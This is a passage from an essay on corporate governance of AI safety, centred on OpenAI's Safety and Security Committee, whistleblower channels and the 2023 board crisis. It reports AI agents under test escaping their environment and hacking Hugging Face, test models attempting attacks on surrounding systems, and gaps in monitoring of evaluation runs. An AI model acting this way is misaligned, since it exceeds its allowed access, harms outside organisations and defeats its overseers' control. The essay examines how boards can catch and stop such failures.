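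Three months is a long time at an AI lab, though, and the law does not help an employee who just emails her boss, as most people would. Anonymity is also weak in a small team. If only four people saw a test result, a manager can probably guess who reported it.

Employees will watch what happens to colleagues who speak up. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) recalls that researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising those concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who remember the case may decide that writing to a director is dangerous.

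Schuett thinks internal auditors could be a safer first contact, because they do not work for the managers a report is likely to criticise. They could also screen out trivial complaints, which a committee of part-time directors has no time for. But the committee should be able to read the original of every report, or the auditors will become another group deciding what the board hears.

### A technical authority outside the launch programme

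The Columbia investigators also found that NASA's safety specialists had been too weak. Engineers worried about the wing had asked three times for pictures of it in orbit, but flight managers did not pursue these requests. The safety staff at the managers' meetings said little. Their offices got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

In August 2003 the Columbia accident investigators recommended an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request for an exception. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. Engineers could then take their concerns to someone with no stake in launching on time.

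A lab could appoint a chief evaluator, with her own budget, to set the tests a model has to pass and rule on any exceptions. She could speak directly to the board's safety committee, and her pay would not depend on launches. Her role would differ from internal audit because she would make technical decisions every day, while the auditors would check later whether she and everyone else had made them properly.

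NASA's later experience shows the limits of such an authority. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed a remaining problem with the foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and approved the launch. Neither adviser tried to block it, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely. Griffin knew that his two most senior technical advisers disagreed with him, which was an improvement on 2003, but he could still choose the less cautious option.

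An independent authority can also lose touch with the lab's technical work. Its staff need to know the newest models in detail, and the researchers they learn from may resent them. Rotating good researchers through the team for a year or two would help, as long as those who block a launch can return to their old jobs without being penalized.

### What OpenAI's overseers knew in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The public information about who saw those signs provides a good test of the channels above.

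The first warnings came from staff. On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to DT Next's reprint of the story, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives answered that testing had to go as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security followed. They spoke anonymously, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages. OpenAI said that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

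Most of the later dates come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describe the early signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers the days after the attack, and The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* gives the date of the attack.

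| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn about poor monitoring of tests | Senior executives | DT Next |
| 26 May | Models under test reach the open internet | An internal team | Metz and Stone |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents moving around OpenAI's network | On-call staff, who let the test continue | The Next Web |
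| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | The Decoder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and blames an unidentified AI system | The public | The Decoder |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer | OpenAI staff, who did not yet suspect their own agents | Fortune |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible | OpenAI's investigators | Fortune |
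| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | The Safety and Security Committee, at the latest | OpenAI (2026) |

The committee appears only in the last row. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The committee may have known something earlier, but neither OpenAI nor the press has reported that it did. By the time OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack, someone at the company had known for 55 days that models under test could reach the internet.

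The staff who let the test continue on 27 June were probably not reckless. According to The Decoder, an employee told TIME that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. NASA had treated foam loss in much the same way, because foam had come loose on many earlier flights without destroying a shuttle. People who see a fault every few weeks stop thinking of it as news, which is a strong argument for a fixed rule about what goes to the board. If OpenAI had required staff to tell the committee about any escape to the internet, the first report would have been due in May. The committee might still have let the tests go on, but it would have had more than six weeks before the attack to ask how staff were monitoring them.

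Better reporting alone would not have been enough, because some of the information did not exist. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. They also said the tests produced so much data that staff struggled to keep up. If monitoring catches only half of all incidents, the 62 per cent chance in the invented example is halved to 31 per cent, however good the two routes to the board are. An internal auditor with no special knowledge of AI could have found this gap by asking for a list of the monitored systems.

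Even Altman, the chief executive, may have known little. Employees told the New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Altman is the only manager among the Foundation's directors. If the directors relied mainly on him for information about security, they were getting it from someone who had heard it from others.

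Outsiders who found security flaws at OpenAI had similar trouble. Researchers from the security firm Hacktron told the company in July that they could get into its internal messages. Stuckey first replied that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another researcher's report got little attention until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. A safety committee could ask for a monthly list of serious reports from outsiders, with how long each had waited for an answer.

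Under the Delaware cases, these events would probably not make OpenAI's directors liable. The directors had a safety committee, which Blue Bell and Boeing lacked, and they could not have consciously ignored emails they never saw. They were not the only ones uninformed, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems without the labs' knowledge.

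In its technical report, OpenAI admitted that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". But it confined the report to technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. That review is more important for the board. If OpenAI publishes it, the review should include the date each warning reached a director.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

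During the investigation, OpenAI reorganised its work on assessing catastrophic risks. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, quotes a spokesperson as saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". In the same article, the publisher, The Next Web, admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the story. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

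Both sides say that separate leaders handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk. According to OpenAI, these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether what remains is still a team.

Whether anyone is responsible for assessing the evidence as a whole matters more to the board than the name. Constantin thinks no single team now has that responsibility. If Jain combines the evidence from every subject before it goes to the Safety Advisory Group and the board, the change may do little harm, and specialists may do better work among colleagues in their own field. But the Hugging Face attack involved both skill at hacking and a willingness to ignore limits. A cyber specialist and an alignment specialist could each have seen only one of these and found nothing alarming enough to report.

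The change also came soon after OpenAI lost its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, and its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. David Robinson, who led its work on safety transparency, left later and published his criticisms in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thinks OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear. He felt he should have stayed to argue for a different approach, but found this almost impossible because the company was moving so fast.

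The Safety and Security Committee should interview everyone who leaves a senior safety job, without managers present. People who are leaving have less to fear than those who stay, although they may still keep quiet to protect their shares or get a good reference. Each interview would take only an hour, and the committee would hear complaints before they appeared in a magazine.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

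On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

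A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who would work within the company. They also asked it to avoid changes that make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups.

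The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI had dismissed them. Korbak said the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access, and she reported her mistake within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and they say OpenAI put nothing in writing.

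*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about how its models work. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

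OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had used Signal, which was not an approved channel, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

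Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employer often has good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and a lab has to protect its secrets even from people who mean well. But as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had punished people for their views would also deny it. Staff therefore learn very little from the denial. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to report a problem has to guess what the three did wrong, and may well keep quiet.

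The Safety and Security Committee does not appear to have answered the letter in public. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI's "research leaders" also issued the public statement two days later. The committee may have written to the three researchers privately or asked management questions of its own. The researchers had written to the committee about management, which it is supposed to supervise, but the only known replies came from managers.

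The committee could settle part of this without publishing anybody's employment record. It could hire an outside lawyer to find out whether OpenAI had written rules on talking to METR when Korbak did so, and whether it applied them to others in the same way. Balesni says he discussed his monitoring proposal with a board member and a senior executive, which the committee can check by asking its colleagues. Staff would learn more from a short public answer to those questions than from another assurance that the company welcomes debate.

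The committee should also give staff a way to reach it outside OpenAI's systems. A phone number and an email account held by the committee's lawyer would be enough. Then neither the company's security team nor anyone who broke into its internal chat could read the messages.

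## Giving a safety committee power over releases and training

A director who hears about a dangerous test result needs some power to act on it. A lab can let its safety committee advise management, let it veto particular decisions, or require its approval before management goes ahead. The choice matters most when the committee does nothing, because a launch then goes ahead unless the committee's approval is required.

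### Advice, veto or approval

Suppose the researchers in the earlier example finish testing a new model on a Thursday, and the chief executive wants to launch it the following Tuesday. If the committee can only advise, its members can send him a memo raising their concerns, but he can launch anyway. If they have a veto, they can stop him, but they have to hear about the plan, read the results, meet and agree within five days, or the model will be released. If the launch requires their approval, he has to wait for their vote.

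An approval rule also gets the committee better information than a veto does. Managers can avoid a veto by not telling the committee about a launch. If they need approval, they can't launch without telling the committee, which can refuse to vote until it has seen the raw results.

Requiring the committee's approval delays every launch, including safe ones. If a lab launches 40 models and features a year and each waits three days for busy directors, the delays add up to 120 days, mostly for harmless products. The directors may also start approving requests without reading them to clear the queue. A lab should therefore require approval only for a few serious decisions, such as launching a model that crosses a danger threshold, and give the committee a veto over the rest.

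Sharing a decision also blurs responsibility for it. If a chief executive ignores advice and the launch goes wrong, he is clearly responsible. If a committee approved the launch, he can blame its vote, and its members can blame the evidence he gave them. Written reasons help an investigator find out later who failed. Management can sign a statement that the evidence is accurate and complete, and the committee can sign the conclusion it drew.

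### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024, initially made recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor chaired it, and its members included Sam Altman and five senior technical staff, among them the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of security and preparedness. The committee must have been well informed, but Altman and his staff were reviewing their own work.

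On 16 September 2024 OpenAI re-formed the committee under Zico Kolter, with three other outside directors and without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The wording left some doubt about whether the committee could delay a release by itself. If it needed the full board's agreement, Altman would still have a vote on the delay.

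By then the committee had reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether o1 was fit to launch. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new framework with clear criteria for later launches. Approving criteria may be more useful than the power to delay a launch, because members need less courage to be strict months ahead, when they aren't yet challenging a launch date.

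OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 could have undone much of this, because it gave the business a separate board with duties to shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI keep the committee at the Foundation and wrote the committee's main powers into their terms.

### What the attorneys general secured

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so management cannot answer an objection just by showing that the model passed its tests. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained the same power for the committee in almost the same words.

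California also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This seems stronger than a power to order a halt, because it suggests that management needs permission before it acts. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the contract, which would show how the right works. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had delayed some models by asking for data "prior to final review". If major launches wait for the committee's final review, it has something close to an approval right in practice.

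Robert Bartlett, who teaches law and business at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. How active that role is depends partly on what counts as safety and security, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. If management decides what counts, it can determine when it needs the committee's approval. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon does, and Not For Private Gain wants to know whether the committee reviewed it.

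The committee's right to information is weaker than its power to halt a release. Its chair is entitled only to what the company's board receives, so managers would not break this term if they told neither body that a model had escaped its test environment. The California agreement does not list events that managers must report to the committee.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", and the same restriction covers the committee's decisions. If delaying a launch would cost the company $2 billion, for example, a committee member can't treat that loss as a reason to vote for the launch.

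The mission can favour a launch, though, for example when a model helps hospitals find security flaws before criminals do. Concern about losing ground to a rival would also count. OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the principles for pursuing the mission, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead, but this commitment does not cover less careful rivals. The restriction also binds only directors, while executives who are not directors shape many of these decisions before the committee sees them.

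California can take a dispute over the agreement to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Foundation must tell the state before materially changing the committee's authority.

### One model from training to launch

The committee becomes involved late in OpenAI's procedure. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cyber abilities and the ability to speed up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model is "High" in cyber if, for instance, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended systems, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

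The hacking model in the example would go through these steps before launch:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal group that advises management.
2. SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how someone could cause severe harm with it, how well the safeguards prevent this and how much risk remains.
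4. SAG recommends the launch, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions.
5. Management approves or rejects the recommendation.
6. The SSC oversees that decision and can halt the release.

The SSC is the first body in the sequence that can overrule management, because management can reject a cautious recommendation from SAG. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, which makes it harder for management to overrule SAG quietly. But by the time the SSC makes its final review, the engineers have usually finished the safeguards and the sales team has a release date in mind, so a refusal is more disruptive than it would have been a few months earlier.

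The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Commercial pressure would be strongest after such a release, but the committee could still insist on the original safeguards because it can halt a release that the thresholds permit.

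The committee has less to work with at the earlier stages.

| Stage | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | SAG, where OpenAI expects a severe risk before launch | Management | Staff who answer monitoring alerts, since August 2026; perhaps the SSC, by requiring safeguards |
| Use by OpenAI's own employees | SAG, for agents that are a large advance | Management | Perhaps the SSC, by requiring safeguards |
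| Public launch | SAG | Management | The SSC, which can halt the release |

### Stopping a model before launch

The power to halt releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during a test. OpenAI's framework covered some work before launch. It applied to powerful agents that only employees used, and it required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. But most of the framework's checks came just before a model went into use, and a model can escape while staff are still testing what it can do.

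The committee might be able to stop a training run with its existing powers. It oversees safety practices in model development as well as deployment, so it could require stronger isolation and hold up any run that lacked it. Management could reply that the agreement mentions halting releases but not training runs. The model would keep training while the two sides argued over the unpublished agreement.

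OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, is narrower than its older framework. It covers models that OpenAI has launched, but it covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get round human oversight. Not For Private Gain calls it watered down and points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking it. OpenAI says the new framework meets the legal minimum and the older one still applies where the company goes further. If so, OpenAI could break most of its strictest promises about training without a penalty under the Californian law.

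In June, on-call staff at OpenAI let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since tightened its control over training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a system that monitors models' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Staff therefore need a reason to let the activity continue, which makes this a small-scale approval rule. They are the right people to apply it because no committee of part-time directors can meet in half an hour.

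By November OpenAI had also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model now has to pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before its public launch. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves open whether a model can reach employees without either body looking at it.

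Some of the new rules are unfinished. In September, OpenAI published guidelines that cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company described safety cases as an "aspirational" goal and was still working on a framework to turn its practices into rules. In November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors who will look first at training and internal use, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors can publish their findings, but their job does not include stopping the work.

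None of these changes gives the SSC a clear power to halt training. It should have that power, through a rule requiring its approval to start the largest training runs and to restart work after a serious incident. Labs do few runs of that size and plan them in advance, so the directors could consider each one without delaying much other work. After an emergency stop, there is also time to ask someone outside management whether it is safe to resume.

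### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so its procedure may have changed. In any version, it matters whether management needs the directors' agreement or only has to inform them, because an executive who only has to inform the board can send it a report and launch the next day.

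Even if Anthropic's board had a binding vote on launches, Dario and Daniela Amodei could both vote on a launch that their own management team had proposed. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, excludes Altman. Anthropic's directors are also allowed to balance stockholders' interests against safety, while OpenAI's directors are not. Anthropic's board has one advantage in that it can dismiss a chief executive who ignores its decision, whereas OpenAI's committee would have to persuade other directors to do so. Telling the trust about a dangerous model helps only if the trustees have time to act through the directors.

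Under Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the lab's AGI Safety Council have to review and approve the response plan. This separates the people who build a model from the people who approve the response, but the councils are internal, so they are not independent of Google's management.

### Who decided the stops of 2026

OpenAI stopped or limited its own work several times in 2026. Most of the details below come from its August and November posts and from *Path to Astra* (2026), its 1 September publication about GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. IT之家 gives the length of the September pause.

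| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or limited | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Staff checked each workload before it resumed |
| July–August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for launch | Resumed after two weeks |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted under new security requirements |
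| September | Access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Began with a small group of testers |
| From 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Resumed after 11 days |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November |

Management probably decided on the August pauses. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September use "we" throughout and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters about the pauses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, management also makes the final decision on SAG's recommendations. But the SSC could have asked for a pause privately, as it had asked for delays before.

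It is unclear who decided to limit access to Astra's cyber abilities, for the same reason. OpenAI's November post again uses "we" when it describes pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the word could mean management, the committee or both. Kolter testified on 12 May, before any of these decisions, so his testimony does not show who made them. The two delays he described concerned earlier models, and Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee had asked for them.

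OpenAI's decisions about Astra in August and September also raised a question well suited to the committee. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It paused many of Astra's training runs and tests but let others continue under stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards good enough for release. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had still not updated the framework and was improvising.

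OpenAI has a reasonable defence. In August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by September it had described Astra's safeguards in some detail, which may count as specifying them. But managers were interpreting a rule that restricted them while a launch was waiting, so somebody else should have had the final say. OpenAI did not say in its posts of 18 August and 1 September whether it had put the question to the committee.

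The committee would have had many questions about OpenAI's test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. A sceptical director might ask how much harm the 8.5 per cent of requests that Astra didn't refuse could do, and whether it behaved so well because it recognised a test based on a famous incident.

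Helen Toner called the August pause a positive sign, according to TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She argued that a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard rather than stop for a fixed period. That seems right, but it gives a lot of power to whoever declares the standard met, which in August was probably management.

Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but expected its survival to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. The security changes had already greatly delayed the company's research, and it estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. But managers who order a pause voluntarily can also end it when a rival launches a product, unless restarting requires the committee's approval.

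### What an unused veto is worth

A committee can influence managers without ever refusing them. Suppose managers can either spend two weeks improving a safeguard before they ask for approval, or ask now and lose six weeks if the committee refuses. If they think the chance of refusal is one in two, they expect to lose three weeks on average by asking now, so they improve the safeguard first. If they think it is one in four, the expected loss is only a week and a half, so they ask now. They will improve the safeguard first as long as they think the chance of refusal is above one in three.

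The committee's power to refuse may influence managers less over time. If years pass without a refusal, managers will think one less likely, and the committee may have to turn something down to be taken seriously again. Its members will also have no practice at refusing and will not know how the chief executive would react.

OpenAI's committee is in a better position than that, because nobody pushed back on its two requests for a delay, according to Kolter. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If management resisted three requests in ten, it would still accept two in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Management may also have accepted the two requests because the delays were short or the models unimportant. A request to delay a flagship model by three months when a rival is about to launch would be a much harder test.

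The committee may deserve some credit even for pauses that management ordered, if managers acted because they expected it to insist. But OpenAI had also just admitted to a very public hack and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, and either could explain its caution. The threat of a refusal is weakest for training, because managers may doubt that the committee can halt it.

OpenAI could provide better evidence of the committee's influence by publishing, a few months after each launch, whether the committee asked for a delay, how long the delay lasted and what changed because of it. The company could do this without revealing technical secrets. Managers would read these reports too, and seeing a few delays would remind them that the committee might refuse the next launch.

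## Removing a chief executive and making the decision hold

A safety committee's refusal works only if the chief executive obeys it and tells the committee the truth. If he doesn't do both, the board's last resort is to dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and four days later agreed to take him back.

Outsiders now know far more about those days than they did at the time. Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the charity's mission, and many of the people involved had to testify under oath. The New Yorker published a long investigation in April 2026. But the court never ruled on whether Altman had deceived his board. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

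### How four directors came to act

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and the board did not replace them. Three of the remaining six worked at the company. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors.

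OpenAI's rules let a majority of directors remove another director by written agreement, without notice or a formal meeting. Departures had shrunk the board from nine directors to six, which lowered the majority from five votes to four, so the three independent directors needed only Sutskever. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his October 2025 testimony posted on the forum LessWrong. He said it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The removal needed all four votes. Two new directors loyal to Altman would have ended the majority, because a board of eight needs five votes.

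Sutskever told the independent directors about his concerns, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever sent all three a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the board's discussions "disappear".

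He also wrote a memo about Brockman, which may be why the New Yorker counted about seventy pages, a figure the blogger thezvi repeats in *OpenAI #16*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with the power his job gave him. The New Yorker described an accumulation of alleged deceptions, each of which might have seemed minor alone, and found no single decisive piece of evidence.

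One of these concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. The memo accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about whether a company lawyer thought the model needed an internal safety review. Another concerned India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required review. According to the New Yorker, Altman briefed the board for hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it only when an employee pulled her aside as she left the meeting.

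Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati. He testified that he "fully believed" her and that it did not occur to him to check her accounts with the other managers she mentioned. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. By 2025 he could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

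Murati had first-hand knowledge, and in later sworn testimony she accused Altman of telling different people opposite things and sometimes deceiving her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings".

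### Five days in November

The board gave Altman a few minutes' notice of his dismissal, by video call. In a statement published that Friday (OpenAI, 2023), it accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. It named Murati interim chief executive, expressed "the utmost confidence" in her, and announced that Brockman would lose his post as chair but stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

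Later evidence suggests that Altman was dismissed over a loss of trust in him. Early press reports had instead linked the dismissal to Q*, a research project that some staff considered a breakthrough.

Altman has said he was ready to accept the decision until others fought back, but The New Yorker's account suggests he played a more active role. He went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", and he told the magazine that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". In a tense call after his dismissal, directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering "I can't change my personality", though he does not recall saying it.

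On Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports from the same testimony that Anthropic expressed "excitement" at first. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Sutskever could not name.

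OpenAI's executives also met the board and warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, an outcome they considered inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think OpenAI was in them.

Murati was soon working to bring Altman back. During the crisis he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). On Sunday, after two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear promised to investigate how the board came to dismiss Altman, which suggests that even the chief executive it chose wanted a fuller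 explanation.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them. On Monday almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By one count, 745 of about 770 employees signed. Other reports from that day give lower figures, partly because people were still signing. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the removal.

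Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, so some accounts date his return to the 22nd. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first. A committee of directors would oversee an independent review. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

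### Why the directors' legal power was not enough

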